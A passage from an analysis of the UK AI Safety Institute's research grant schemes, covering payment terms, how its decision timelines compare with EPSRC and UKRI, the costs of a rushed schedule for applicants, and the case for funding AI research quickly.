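A small non-profit with £40,000 in reserves would spend all of it by the end of month four. It would then need to borrow, and would owe £80,000 by month 12. At 10 per cent a year, the interest would come to about £3,700, which the grant might well not cover. A bank could also refuse the loan, because the non-profit could repay it only if AISI approved the report. With monthly payment, the non-profit would never need more than £20,000, which it could take from its reserves.

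A university with an income of £500 million a year receives £120,000 about every two hours. If it waited 14 months to be paid that amount, it would lose about £3,000 in interest at 4 per cent, compared with £400 under monthly payment, and either loss would be negligible for a university of that size.

The interest is a smaller problem for the charity than the risk that AISI rejects the final report, which would cost it three times its reserves and probably force it to close. Responsible trustees would be reluctant to take that risk even if they expected the research to go well. The original terms therefore probably discouraged some of the small organisations eligible for the fund, and AISI did not change them for three months.

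Payment at the end protects public money, since a recipient can't take the grant and disappear. Monthly payment in arrears keeps most of this protection because AISI still pays only for costs the recipient has already paid. AISI would have to check 12 claims instead of one, but the extra administration seems worthwhile if it lets small charities take part. A new charity with only £5,000 in the bank still couldn't start without money in advance, which government departments are generally reluctant to provide.

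### Compared with a research council

EPSRC, which helped run the systemic competition, is the natural comparison. Its *Our service standards* sets a target of telling 90 per cent of applicants the outcome within 26 weeks (182 days). EPSRC has sometimes had trouble with demand, and it adjusted its timetable after a very large number of applications in 2023, according to UKRI's *Council transition to the new Funding Service*. *EPSRC standard grants*, the Oxford Mathematical Institute's guide for its researchers, gives up to five months as the typical time for a decision, with a short delay before the grant can begin.

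Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that UKRI as a whole took a median of 195 days in 2025–26 to process proposals on subjects researchers chose themselves, and 127 days for calls on a set theme. The second figure is the fairer comparison because AISI's competitions had set themes.

| | Days from application or deadline to decision |
|---|---|
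| EPSRC, target for 90% of applicants | 182 |
| UKRI, median for calls on a set theme | 127 |
| Systemic grants, planned | about 50 |
| Systemic grants, Queen Mary's project | 90 at most |
| Challenge Fund, limits at launch | 196 to 210 |
| Challenge Fund, revised limits | 56 to 70 |

The Challenge Fund's original time limits were longer than EPSRC's target, which is surprising for an institute that describes itself as a start-up inside government. AISI might have moved faster than these limits required, but applicants had to plan around them.

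AISI had planned to take about 50 days over the systemic grants, while UKRI wants to reduce its median for themed calls to 60 days over the next five years. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the reviews for AISI, so they can evidently organise a fast competition when asked. It is less clear that they could do so for every call, since AISI's needed more than 150 volunteers in a single week.

### What the hurry cost

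A six-week call gives a university team less than six weeks to apply. According to the University of Oxford's *Overview and deadlines*, the research office normally asks for applications five working days before the funder's deadline. An Oxford team therefore had until 19 November, 35 days after the call opened and only 13 days after AISI's webinar. A team that met its partners in October had very little time to agree on a project.

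Researchers who had followed the announcement in Seoul knew the subject, the approximate number of grants and the basic rules from May, so they had 188 days to prepare before the deadline. AISI hoped to find groups it knew little about, but these were probably the least likely to have noticed a government announcement.

UKRI had even less time to match applications to reviewers. Applicants could submit until 11:59 p.m. on Tuesday 26 November, and UKRI planned to open the review at 9 a.m. on the Thursday. That left one working day to check and distribute more than 300 applications, which would take more than 15 hours at three minutes each. Staff could have started early on the applications that had already arrived, but many researchers submit on the last day. The competition covered subjects as different as telecoms and courts, so staff working in a hurry could easily send a proposal to a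 reviewer who knew little about its subject.

Shortlisted teams had from mid-December to 9 January to prepare their budgets and other paperwork. Most universities close between Christmas and New Year, so this left about 13 working days. AISI saved time by collecting the paperwork before choosing the winners, but 62 of the 82 shortlisted teams, and their finance offices, did this work without getting a grant.

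The planned time between decision and start was the least realistic part of the schedule. In the official listing, the AI Safety Institute scheduled the final decision for mid-January, three weeks before the start. But the UK government planned to confirm the winners at the end of January, leaving only a few days before the start. In that time a university has to accept the grant, set up an account, agree contracts with its partners and advertise any new post.

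Partners abroad make this slower. The AI Safety Institute expected the British organisation to have any necessary collaboration agreements in place by the start of the project. On the Oxford project with McGill and Mila, the partners had to settle who owned the software and how the money would reach Montreal. University lawyers can spend several weeks on such an agreement, and each institution has its own preferred terms. A cautious partner won't hire anyone until the agreement is signed.

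An early start does not help a team that still has to hire. If the team advertises a post on 5 February, chooses someone in mid-March and waits three months for them to work their notice, the researcher arrives in mid-June. If UKRI had moved the start of the grant to April, the researcher would have arrived on the same day with two more months of funding left.

Rushing the financial checks is risky too. The National Audit Office argues that a funder can take bold risks on research only if it manages the risk of fraud and error well. Its auditors had found weaknesses in UKRI's overall system of checks for several years running, although the controls on the individual grants they examined were adequate.

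AISI could have avoided much of this pressure without delaying the projects. Opening the call in mid-August instead of October would have left two more months for reviewing, contracts and hiring before 5 February.

### The case for fast grants

The best reason to fund research quickly is that results about AI models soon go out of date. Willis and colleagues found that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when each agent put its own gain first. A regulator who relied on tests of the older models would have been too optimistic. Slow funding makes such mistakes more likely, because the evidence is already old when it arrives.

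The AI models available to researchers can change after they apply for a grant. In the Southampton project on locating photographs, the model that did best in the main test was GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, more than four months after the deadline for proposals. Grainge and colleagues submitted their paper on 27 August, 146 days after AISI published the winners. If AISI had used all of EPSRC's 182 days, the team might have waited until 27 May for a decision, leaving only three months before they submitted the paper.

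The project also produced a policy report, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, which warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and damage to free expression. Other UKRI programmes also supported the work, so the AISI grant was not the only reason for its pace.

When the call opened, techUK (2024) approved of the timetable and thought its speed reflected the urgency of the subject. Speed was also easier to justify because the grants were small, so a few more bad choices would do less harm. UKRI's average competitive grant was £0.5 million in 2022–23, and even AISI's largest was 40 per cent of that.

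But a quick decision shortens only one part of the research. The King's team published its study of hundreds of agents about 450 days after the application deadline. Deciding in 50 days instead of UKRI's median of 127 saves 77 days, about 15 per cent of the time the project would have taken from deadline to paper with the slower decision. This is useful, but a team could save as much time by already employing the right researcher, or by writing software to rerun the experiment whenever a new model comes out.

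Speed also matters more for some projects than others. A test of which models can locate a stalker's victim becomes less useful every few months. A study of why planning officers ignore official guidance will probably be as useful in the summer as in the spring, and it needs time to win the councils' trust. AISI gave both kinds of project the same start date and 12 months to finish. It could have let the Southampton team begin in February and given the Cambridge team until May to find councils and hire researchers.
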